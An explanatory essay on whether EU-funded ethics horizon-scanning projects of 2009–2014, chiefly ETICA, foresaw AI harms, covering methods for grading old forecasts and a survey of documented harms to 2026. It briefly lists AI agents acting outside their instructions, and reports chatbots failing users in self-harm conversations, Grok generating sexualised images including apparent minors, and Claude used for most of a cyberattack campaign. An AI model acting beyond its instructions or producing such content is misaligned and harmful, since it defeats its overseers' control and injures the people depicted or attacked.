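# Did European ethical horizon scanning of 2009–2014 foresee the harms of AI?

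## What ethical horizon scanning was, and who did it in Europe from 2009 to 2014

Ethical horizon scanning is a systematic search, before a technology is in wide use, for the ethical problems it may cause. Between 2009 and 2014 several groups of European philosophers, lawyers and social scientists did this for information and communication technology (ICT), most of them with grants from the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. The best documented project is ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications). Its researchers called an ICT "emerging" if they expected it to matter socially within 10 to 15 years. Fifteen years from the project's end in 2011 is 2026, so anyone can now compare ETICA's list with what happened.

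The grants came from Science in Society, a small part of the EU's Seventh Framework Programme for research. In its *Work Programme 2008* (2007), the European Commission asked for research on ethical issues "for which no European or international guidelines exist", and named ICT as an area with little guidance. It wanted the "early identification of ethical issues" and advice on what these meant for EU policy. The Commission's *Call Fiche* (2007), the notice that opened the competition on 30 November 2007, set aside about €25 million for the whole call, of which this topic was a small part. Applicants could request at most €1 million for a research project.

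### Why the Commission paid

One reason for ethical horizon scanning was the data scandals in the news at the time. ETICA's *Final Report Summary*, published on CORDIS, the Commission's database of the research it funds, introduces the project's results with typical news stories: a government loses data, an official spies on a potential girlfriend through a police database, a company sells the data of underage users. In one real case, on 20 November 2007, ten days before the call opened, the British government admitted that its tax office had lost two discs holding the records of 25 million people. ETICA's researchers complained that Western societies usually waited for the outcry, looked for someone to blame and only then considered how to prevent a repetition. They thought it desirable and possible to start earlier.

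The researchers gave this reasoning at the end of their project. In its text for the 2008 topic, the European Commission referred to missing guidelines and didn't mention a scandal. A year later, in the Commission's *Work Programme 2009* (2008), officials also expressed concern about data. They doubted whether citizens knew what information others stored about them, why, and for how long. They pointed to smart cameras, data mining and radio-frequency tags, and noted that part of Europe's privacy law was older than these techniques. Two further projects, PRESCIENT and PRACTIS, came out of that call.

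Officials and researchers also saw biotechnology as a model and a warning. They had a model in the working group on the ethical, social and legal aspects of biotechnology, which the Commission had set up in the early 1990s. According to CORDIS, the team behind ICT-ETHICS, another project from the 2008 call, told the Commission that computing urgently needed the same type of analysis because the existing reflection was "fragmented and ad hoc". The warning came from genetically modified food. Von Schomberg (2011), in *Towards Responsible Research and Innovation in the Information and Communication Technologies*, recalled how companies had put modified soya on the European market in the mid-1990s as an accomplished fact. Greenpeace, which had not previously treated such crops as an environmental concern, rejected them outright.

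The Commission tried to act sooner on nanotechnology, and in 2008 it adopted a code of conduct for research in that field. ICT was a natural next candidate. Some of the motives were commercial. The ICT-ETHICS team argued that late regulation might deter innovation, and that early study would help industry anticipate reactions to its products. These motives arguably led the search to favour problems that would make the public reject a product over problems that come with products people like.

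### Collingridge's dilemma

All of this responded to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, its makers can change it cheaply, but nobody yet knows how people will use it or whom it will hurt. By the time people learn this from its use, companies have invested in one design, customers rely on it and other products depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

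Von Schomberg gives the example of the Dutch "smart meter", which was meant to help people save by recording their household's energy use in detail. The readings might also have let outsiders work out whether anyone was at home, and the Netherlands rejected the meter's introduction on privacy grounds. He thinks the designers could have avoided the trouble by involving the people affected from the start. The case was a mild one, because the objection came after the engineers had settled the design but before most homes had the meter, when it could still be refused. Governing bodies also failed to anticipate how the internet would be used, but they had no comparable chance to refuse it.

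One way out of the dilemma is to try to learn about effects sooner, and the other is to try to keep technologies easy to correct later. Collingridge had more confidence in the second. The European projects mostly tried to learn about effects sooner, so their value depends on whether people can foresee ethical problems 10 or 15 years ahead.

### Anticipatory ethics and foresight

Anticipatory ethics is the ethical study of technologies still in development, based on their likely future uses. The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey, who devised one version of it, describes the method in a survey of the field, *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017). The analyst first projects products, uses and effects with futures research techniques such as scenarios, trend analysis or Delphi panels (repeated rounds of questions to experts), then looks for ethical issues in the projected uses. A typical conclusion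 is that technology X will probably lead to uses that harm privacy, so its makers should develop it in a way that keeps the harm small. Brey counts ETICA among these approaches.

Other methods need less knowledge of the future. For example, someone who objects to genetic engineering as playing God is judging the technology as it already is, and doesn't need to forecast its products. But such general objections identify only a few issues. Brey also describes an experimental approach, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed. Its supporters doubt that anyone can know a technology's social effects beforehand, so they would treat introducing the technology as an experiment on society. They would run it in small steps and under ethical conditions, such as containing the hazards and getting approval from a democratically legitimate body. Collingridge's own preference was similar in spirit.

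Brey defends anticipation as the only way to get a detailed and comprehensive view of what is coming, but he concedes that projections of this sort have "often been completely off". They are more accurate over one to five years than over thirty. ETICA looked 10 to 15 years ahead, which is between those ranges.

Partly for this reason, practitioners prefer the word foresight. Foresight means exploring several possible futures to guide present choices, unlike forecasting, which means predicting what will happen. Bernd Carsten Stahl, a professor at De Montfort University in Leicester, coordinated ETICA. In his chapter of the volume that von Schomberg edited, he presented it as a foresight project meant to widen the choice among futures and help people select a desirable one. He also called its selection of technologies "a good guess".

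In their final report on CORDIS, ETICA's researchers acknowledged that the technologies they described might never become socially relevant, that the ethical issues might take other forms, and that they might have missed the most important ones. They argued that such limited knowledge was still better than waiting passively for events. But they had also set out to learn whether one could make "reasonable and transparent predictions" about the ethical issues that technologies would raise. ETICA explored possibilities but also judged some outcomes likely, and it is mainly those judgments that can turn out to be wrong.

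### Responsible research and innovation

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is the European policy idea that researchers should anticipate the effects of their work, involve the public and adjust in response. René von Schomberg, a philosopher and an official in the Commission's research directorate, wrote the definition that most shaped the early debate. He defined RRI as a "transparent, interactive process" in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other". Together they consider whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

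He tied these three tests to documents the EU had already adopted. An "ethically acceptable" product, for example, must among other things respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to privacy. Foresight is one tool in his scheme, alongside privacy impact assessments, codes of conduct, technical standards, public debate and building ethical principles into a design.

The term "responsible research and innovation" (RRI) was older, but it appeared in EU policy quite suddenly. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, date its public arrival to two meetings in May 2011. At the first, in Brussels, a senior Commission official told experts, "We need your help to define responsible research and innovation." About a week later, at the French embassy in London, the head of the Science in Society programme announced funding for RRI research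 and plans for an expert group, and von Schomberg's definition was circulated.

Owen and colleagues, three British academics, then gave the idea more structure. They found three features in the debate:

- People outside science should have a say in what research is for, in addition to a say in which risks are tolerable.
- Anticipation, reflection and public deliberation should be able to change the direction of research and policy. They called this responsiveness.
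- Responsibility itself needs rethinking, because innovation is a collective activity whose consequences nobody can fully predict.

They were also wary of the new term. They remarked that few people would argue for irresponsible research, and asked whether the term might simply repackage old ideas to ease the way for goals policymakers had already chosen. They also saw a difficulty with von Schomberg's anchor, the aims in the EU's treaties, because aims such as economic growth and environmental protection can conflict.

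ETICA ended in the same month as the two meetings, so RRI cannot explain why the Commission paid for it or for the other projects from the 2008 and 2009 calls. The people who did the work, and later readers, came to understand it as RRI.

### The main exercises

| Exercise | Dates | Method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETICA | April 2009 to May 2011 | Analysis of published literature, then ethical evaluation | Ethical issues of emerging ICT |
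| EGAIS | May 2009 to February 2012 | Questionnaires and interviews with leaders of research projects | How EU-funded technical projects deal with ethics |
| PRESCIENT | January 2010 to March 2013 | Conceptual analysis, five case studies, review of public opinion surveys | Privacy and data protection in new technologies |
| PRACTIS | January 2010 to March 2013 | Horizon scan, expert survey, survey of school pupils, scenarios | Future effects of technology on privacy |
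| UK Framework for RRI in ICT | From 2011 | Guidance for researchers, drawing on ETICA | Responsible practice in British computing research |
| Opinion of the European Group on Ethics | February 2012 | Deliberation by an appointed committee | Ethics of ICT |
| RoboLaw | 2012 to 2014 | Legal and ethical analysis | Regulation of robots |

ETICA's dates come from its own website. PRESCIENT's come from *Privacy and emerging fields of science and technology*, the project record kept by Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the German research organisation that coordinated PRESCIENT. The dates for the other two EU projects of those years come from copies of the Commission's project records, headed *EGAIS* and *PRACTIS*. According to CORDIS's *Conference on co-responsible implementation of governance approaches in technological projects*, EGAIS held its final conference in Brussels on 23 January 2012, which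 is consistent with the dates in its project record.

The teams differed in how much they tried to foresee. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for PRACTIS, that project's team looked twenty years ahead and further, and deliberately looked beyond ICT to nanotechnology, medicine and robotics. In the plan that CORDIS published for PRESCIENT, the partners were to study five emerging technologies and then build a method for assessing others. The EGAIS researchers hardly looked ahead at all. They wrote to 73 leaders of EU technology projects to learn how they dealt with ethics, and 19 returned the questionnaire, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for EGAIS.

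The groups were also connected. Two philosophers at the University of Namur, Stephen Rainey and Philippe Goujon, worked on both ETICA and EGAIS. According to ETICA, many of its results went into the UK Framework, and its researchers expected the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, to use them too. Where the groups identified the same problem, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

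### Artificial intelligence at the time

In 2009 most AI systems in use did one narrow task each. Engineers decided which features of the data mattered, and a statistical program learned how to weigh them. Such programs filtered spam, recommended films, translated web pages roughly and read number plates. Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009 and announced the project in 2010. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that October Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone. No system could then hold an open-ended conversation, write a usable essay or produce a convincing photograph on request.

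European researchers in the ethics of computing were focused on other technologies. The EGAIS team treated ambient intelligence (sensors and computers that are built into everyday surroundings and respond to whoever is present) as representative of ICT research. The flagship developments in the ICT-ETHICS plan on CORDIS were a personal health system, a humanoid robot assistant, radio-frequency tags and biometric identification.

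The change came in the autumn of 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a "deep" neural network, one with many layers that learns its own features from examples, in the main annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, it missed about 15% of the pictures, against 26% for the runner-up. Large technology companies moved quickly into deep learning, and in 2014 researchers at Facebook reported a face-matching system that came close to human accuracy on a standard test. By the time of the Toronto result, ETICA and EGAIS had closed, the European Group on Ethics had published its opinion, and PRESCIENT and PRACTIS had only months left. Of the seven exercises, only RoboLaw and the UK Framework did much of their work after it.

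In December 2026, the leading general-purpose AI models write software, prove theorems that had been open for decades, and work as agents, often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. The methods for making these models do what their makers intend are still imperfect.

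## How to judge a list of ethical issues after the fact

Suppose a forecaster listed "privacy" as a concern in 2011, and some years later police arrested an innocent man because software had mistaken his face for someone else's. Whether the forecaster foresaw this depends on how much detail we expect from a forecast. A grader should decide that before reading the old lists, because afterwards it is too easy to ask for only as much detail as a favourite list contains.

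### Matches, misses and false alarms

A forecast can match a harm at three levels of detail:

- A theme match means that the forecaster named the general value at stake, such as privacy, and no more.
- A mechanism match means that the forecaster described how the harm would come about, even if they named the wrong device.
- A case match means that the forecaster described the mechanism and also named the use or the people affected.

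A miss is a harm that occurred but that the forecaster did not raise at any of these levels. A false alarm is a problem that the forecaster emphasized but that had not appeared on any notable scale by the end of 2026.

In the case of face recognition, the forecast "New technologies will threaten privacy" is a theme match. "Cameras in public places will feed software that recognises passers-by without their knowledge" is a mechanism match, and would still be one if the forecaster had put the cameras on household robots. "Police will compare street-camera pictures with a database of faces and arrest people who merely look like a suspect" is a case match.

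Real forecasts often fall between the levels. In *ETICA Workshop on Computer Ethics*, Stahl and Flick summarise ETICA's analysis that robots can threaten privacy because they move around and so can collect data in new ways. This says more than the word "privacy" alone, but it is still only a theme match for face recognition because it doesn't explain how a machine would identify anyone, let alone misidentify them. The lower grade is safer in doubtful cases because graders who know the outcome tend to grade too high.

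### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged issues that later occurred. Recall is the share of actual harms that the forecaster flagged. A forecaster who flags only near-certainties will have high precision and low recall, and one who flags everything will have the reverse.

Medicine offers a rare case in which researchers measured both recall and precision. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), Simpson, Hyde and colleagues evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which gave early warning of new health technologies. They treated each prediction like a diagnostic test result, and three to five years later they asked experts which technologies had made a difference. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that mattered (recall), with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%, but only 14% of the technologies it flagged mattered (precision). These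 figures imply that only about 6% of the technologies had a large impact. When the thing sought is that rare, even a fairly good scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Simpson and colleagues called the accuracy acceptable, which makes sense if an unneeded warning does less harm than a missed technology.

An invented list of ten issues shows how much the required level of detail matters. The table compares the list with twelve harms that AI had caused or contributed to by the end of 2026.

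| Harm | Matching item on the invented list | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrongful or discriminatory automated decisions | "Software that learns from past decisions will repeat their bias" | Mechanism |
| 2. Surveillance and mistaken identification by face recognition | "Privacy" | Theme |
| 3. Deaths and injuries from automated driving | "Self-driving cars will hit pedestrians whom their sensors fail to recognise" | Case |
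| 4. Harmful content spread by recommendation systems | "Autonomy" | Theme |
| 5. Fabricated sexual images and impersonation | None | Miss |
| 6. AI-aided fraud and cyberattack | "Security" | Theme |
| 7. False statements relied on as fact | None | Miss |
| 8. Emotional dependence and self-harm linked to chatbots | "People will grow attached to robots that imitate affection" | Mechanism |
| 9. Creative work and personal data taken for training | "Privacy" | Theme |
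| 10. Harm to workers, both lost jobs and badly paid data labelling | "Translation programs will take work from freelance translators" | Case |
| 11. Energy and water use | "More computing will need more electricity" | Mechanism |
| 12. AI agents acting outside their instructions | None | Miss |

The other two items on the list, "Office workers will buy brain implants to keep up with their colleagues" and "Robots will demand legal rights", are false alarms.

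A list's recall depends on what counts as a match. If any match counts, the forecaster flagged nine of the twelve harms, a recall of 75%. If a match must include the mechanism, the forecaster flagged five (42%), and if it must include the case, two (17%).

Precision is eight out of ten if any match counts and five out of ten if a match must include the mechanism. Some graders would leave out the three one-word items as impossible to mark, which gives five out of seven. With real lists, precision is harder to work out than recall, because an issue, such as unequal access to technology, can materialise without being one of the twelve harms. Changing one grade moves recall by eight percentage points, so plain counts are less misleading than percentages.

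### How others have graded old forecasts

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published a book-length review of futurists. To avoid picking people for their successes, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and he scored their forecasts as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked at Google, has claimed that 86% of his forecasts came true. Luu checked the list behind that claim and found that 4 out of 59 had, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, made forecasts that were mostly too vague to score. Some forecasts failed because of their timing. For example, Kurzweil expected telephones that translate speech in the early 2000s, and people have them now.

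For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as having been right, which he admits is a biased way to choose. He scored the programmer Steve Yegge's nine forecasts from 2004 at 4.5 on a strict reading, and at seven or eight if roughly right counted. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild predictions. That is perfect precision, but as Luu points out, Caplan's method would never give early warning of a big change. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and studied their own mistakes.

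Other graders have given futurists better marks. Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a study he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research on the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb's researchers searched 475 files of the writers' non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions, nearly all of them for at least 30 years ahead. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were right, and about 35% of Heinlein's. Luu objected that Karnofsky had left near misses out of the count instead of counting them as misses, and that Arb had accepted statements that something "may well" happen. He agreed, though, that the three writers did clearly better than the futurists on his own list.

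The method of combining ratings can affect the result as much as the ratings themselves. In another project, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. Luu showed that 12% count as true when all the votes are pooled, but only 3% when the votes on each forecast are averaged first.

*What we got wrong*, a review by the EU Institute for Security Studies, looks for the causes of failed forecasts instead of calculating a score. Most of the forecasts came from outsiders, but some came from the EU's own 2012 report *Global Trends to 2030*. The causes include treating the future as more of the present, extending a recent trend in a straight line, assuming that a new thing must replace an old one, fear, and hope. For instance, the 2012 report predicted ever more freedom of expression online, which the institute attributed partly to hope. The review leaves out events that forecasters failed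 to foresee, such as Brexit, so it can't be used to calculate recall. It also claims that translation will always require a human translator, which now looks wrong. Its general conclusion, that people find it easier to think up new developments than to anticipate how others will respond to them, has held up better.

Ecologists have assessed a scan that resembles ETICA's more closely. In 2009 a group of them listed 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife. Ten years later they reviewed their own list and judged that five issues had had widespread effects, six moderate effects and one a low effect, while three had not emerged. In *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologists Blog, 2019), they added that the most successful issues were often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic.

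### What can distort the grades

Vague items cannot be proved wrong. A forecaster who wrote only "privacy, security, autonomy, dignity, justice" would get theme matches for most of the twelve harms without knowing anything about technology. EUISS gives the example of a prediction in the 2012 report that people would feel empowered as part of a global human community, which nobody can check.

ETICA's method made this problem likely. Stahl and Flick explain that the researchers based their ethical analysis on the general features of each technology. When the researchers gave the same technology descriptions to outsiders at a summer school, the outsiders mostly discussed particular applications, such as robots in healthcare or the military. Stahl and Flick asked how ethicists could include more detailed analyses of that kind. The best remedy is for the grader to report the three levels separately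 and give theme matches little weight.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. It makes vague wording look accurate. The designer Buckminster Fuller once said in an interview that the future would have an accounting system for wealth based on energy, and admirers later credited him with predicting Bitcoin because creating it uses electricity. Luu checked the interview and found that Fuller's system was nothing like Bitcoin. In the invented list above, a lenient grader could stretch "privacy" to cover fabricated sexual images, which would raise recall from nine harms to ten.

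Graders can limit hindsight bias if they choose the harms and define the grading levels in advance, quote the forecaster's own words, and ask what a reader in 2011 would have pictured. They can also invite correction, as Arb did when it published its grades and offered five dollars for each one that a critic persuaded it to change. No procedure can remove the bias entirely, because whoever lists the harms already knows what happened. The bias probably distorts absolute scores more than comparisons between projects. Even so, AI was only one of the eleven technologies ETICA covered, so graders cannot use a list of AI harms to test what its researchers wrote about the other ten.

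When people heed a warning, they may prevent the harm, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. EUISS mentions the fear that computers would crash on 1 January 2000, a failure that technicians prevented by fixing the machines. Simpson and colleagues had the same difficulty, since early warning systems in medicine are mainly meant to help control the spread of new technologies. For AI, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues that early research on biased algorithms kept discrimination below the level one might have feared, but it provides no measurement to support this.

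A warning should get credit for preventing a harm only if there is evidence that somebody acted on it, in time, and in a way that could have worked. Otherwise, anyone whose prediction failed could claim that the warning prevented the harm. Graders also need a deadline, because forecasters canLater extend their predictions. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". ETICA's researchers set their own limit of 10 to 15 years.

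Critics can also call a warning a false alarm too soon. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics accused regulators of acting against a risk that was minor or did not exist. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists had since become highly confident that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified, including saccharin and the American response to swine flu in 1976. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The strict test partly explains why so few qualified, but the study is still a good reason to treat "false alarm" as a statement only about what had happened by a certain date.

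An item that seems to be missing may also be in a document that is hard to find. ETICA's detailed findings are in two project reports, D.1.2 on the technologies and D.2.2 on the ethical issues, and the published summaries are much shorter. ETICA still has a website, where the researchers list a policy brief and a magazine among their most important outputs, but such sites eventually disappear. One quotation is enough to establish a match, but a miss is established only for the documents that somebody has checked. However, a warning that appeared only in a technical annex probably did little to alert policymakers.

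### Whether foresight claims to predict

ETICA's researchers could object to being graded at all, on the grounds that describing a future that never arrived is not a mistake. They presented the project as foresight, and Stahl and Flick wrote that it "does not claim to know the future" and only outlines "possible futures". In the final report on CORDIS, the researchers said they made weaker claims to truth than traditional science does and wanted to give society and policymakers something reasonable to discuss.

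The researchers' own wording partly undermines the objection. In the same paper, Stahl and Flick put the reach of "truth claims about emerging technologies" at around 15 years. In the final report, the researchers called their statements "predictions" even when they admitted they might be wrong. They judged, for example, that quantum computing would probably not mature within about ten years. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) likewise relied on "methodologically sound forecasting and futures studies" to overcome uncertainty.

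The objection does affect how much each kind of error should count. False alarms count for less against people who lay out several possible futures, because they cannot expect all of them to happen. Misses still count in full, because a search meant to widen the view of what might happen has failed if its list omits something important that later happens. Recall at the level of mechanism is therefore probably the fairest single measure of such a project.

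People in the field have done little testing of this kind. In *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, a blog post from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, the blogger complains that neither Brey nor later reviewers evaluated how well any forecasting method performs. The blogger also asserts, without data, that these methods do no better than chance. Nobody seems to have published a systematic grading of ETICA or the other European ethics projects.

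## The harms AI had produced by the end of 2026

Grading the old forecasts also requires knowing what harm AI has done, but nobody keeps a complete record of it. The evidence varies in quality. Some claims are proven, meaning that a court, a regulator or an official inquiry has established the facts, or the company responsible has admitted them. Others are still allegations in lawsuits. Often the dispute is only about the size of the harm. For example, economists accept that AI will replace some workers but disagree about how many.

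### What incident records can show

The AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are the two best-known public records of harm from AI. Editors build the first from news reports that people send in. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the second, which gathers news articles automatically. Both are good for finding cases, but they count reports of harm and don't measure the harm itself.

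Journalists prefer incidents that are surprising or controversial. Only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them through reports in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Large companies get more attention than small ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, covers only companies registered with the American stock-market regulator and so leaves out private ones such as OpenAI. Yet OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could be because OpenAI's products do more harm, have more users or get more press coverage.

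Slow harms hardly appear in incident data. When a child comes to depend on a chatbot over many months, there is seldom an event for a journalist to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its data on 1,331 incidents involving children.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading raw incident counts can be. It examines how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in people who had turned to them for support. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these instances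 came from two entries about chatbots in general.

They then used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate that about 2.4 million conversations went badly in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third. Total harm grew even though chatbots became safer per conversation, and the incident counts could not have shown this. The estimate is rough because it assumes that OpenAI's results on difficult conversations hold for every chatbot. It also counts bad answers, most of which probably don't lead to an injury.

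The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of research by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with nominees from over 30 countries on its advisory panel. It describes how strong the evidence for each risk is, which a database cannot do. But it covers only general-purpose AI and only research published before December 2025. It also leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition included, so about half of the twelve harms have to be traced through other sources.

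### 1. Wrongful or discriminatory automated decisions

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a system to detect incorrect applications for childcare benefit. It used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The system scored each application, and civil servants made extra checks on risky ones. A parliamentary inquiry into the scandal reported in February 2024. The tax office had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

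Several official bodies confirmed the discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks, as NL Times reported in *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The Dutch data protection authority found that in May 2018 the tax office still listed 1.4 million people as dual nationals, although it should have deleted that information in 2014. The authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million, a record at the time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

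AI caused part of this harm. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, describes one of the algorithms that selected applicants for checks as self-learning, meaning that it could adjust itself from experience without a programmer specifying each change. But officials made the accusations and demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes. Nobody knows how many families would have escaped if the tax office had randomly chosen whom to check.

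Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than AI in the present sense. According to Information Age, the government divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported earning nothing while unemployed, so the software would find a discrepancy and automatically raise a debt.

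According to Mortgage Business, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement that day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A forecaster could have foreseen this harm without knowing anything about machine learning.

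### 2. Surveillance and mistaken identification by face recognition

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition software had wrongly matched a blurred picture of a shoplifter to his old driving-licence photograph. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition result alone. By 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union, which had represented him, had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number is unknown because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

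Earlier tests had given a reason to expect such errors. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Identifying a person is a different task, but when the American standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

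People also object to being identified correctly. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a searchable database of more than 30 billion photographs it had collected from the internet without the consent of the people in them.

### 3. Deaths and injuries from automated driving

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. In April 2024 the American road safety regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot. The regulator had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver, such as not paying attention, apparently played a part. In August 2025 a jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, and ordered the company to pay $243 million. Tesla contested the verdict.

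The investigation also shows how much an incident database can leave out. The regulator had reviewed 956 crashes, but the AI Incident Database listed Tesla as the deployer in only 39 entries, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Tesla was still among the companies with the most entries.

Cars without drivers have also hurt people, not only cars like those Teslas, which all had a person at the wheel and which some might not count as automated. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to the regulator.

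Automated driving has caused proven harm, but that doesn't mean it has made roads more dangerous overall. Researchers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities and found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but the difference is large enough that the benefit is probably real.

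### 4. Harmful content spread by recommendation systems

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". In her last six months she had saved, shared or liked about 2,100 Instagram posts about depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner also found that the platforms' algorithms had shown her some of this material without her asking for it, and that the material had contributed more than minimally to her death. An inquest does not assign legal liability, but few other cases link a recommendation system to a death on evidence that an official examined in public.

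Political effects are much harder to establish. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. The court could consider the campaign itself, but nobody has shown how many votes it changed. In an experiment around the American election of 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. This changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on how polarised they were.

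The evidence on political content that AI itself writes is similar. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments such content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that it was not yet widely used for manipulation. Election disinformation is therefore one of the harms that exist but whose size is disputed.

### 5. Fabricated sexual images and impersonation

In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, schoolboys used an app to turn ordinary photographs of more than 20 girls into fake nudes, which they shared on WhatsApp. The following year a youth court found 15 minors responsible and sentenced them to a year's probation.

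Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Anyone on X could see that the images existed, but these totals are extrapolations by a group that campaigns against such content. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations.

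Bengio and colleagues likewise say the occurrence of such images is well documented, but systematic data on how common they are is limited. Mengesha and colleagues think incident reports are the wrong way to measure this harm, because it is now common enough to measure with population surveys.

### 6. AI-aided fraud and cyberattack

Early in 2024 an employee of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video call in Hong Kong with people who looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the employee followed their instructions to make 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million. Hong Kong police described the case, and Arup later confirmed it was the victim.

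Much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that criminals and government-linked groups use general-purpose AI in their operations. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

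The trend is impossible to calculate at present. Mengesha and colleagues tried to calculate it for both cyberattacks and deepfake scams but gave up, because attackers do not disclose their activity and victims rarely report failed attempts.

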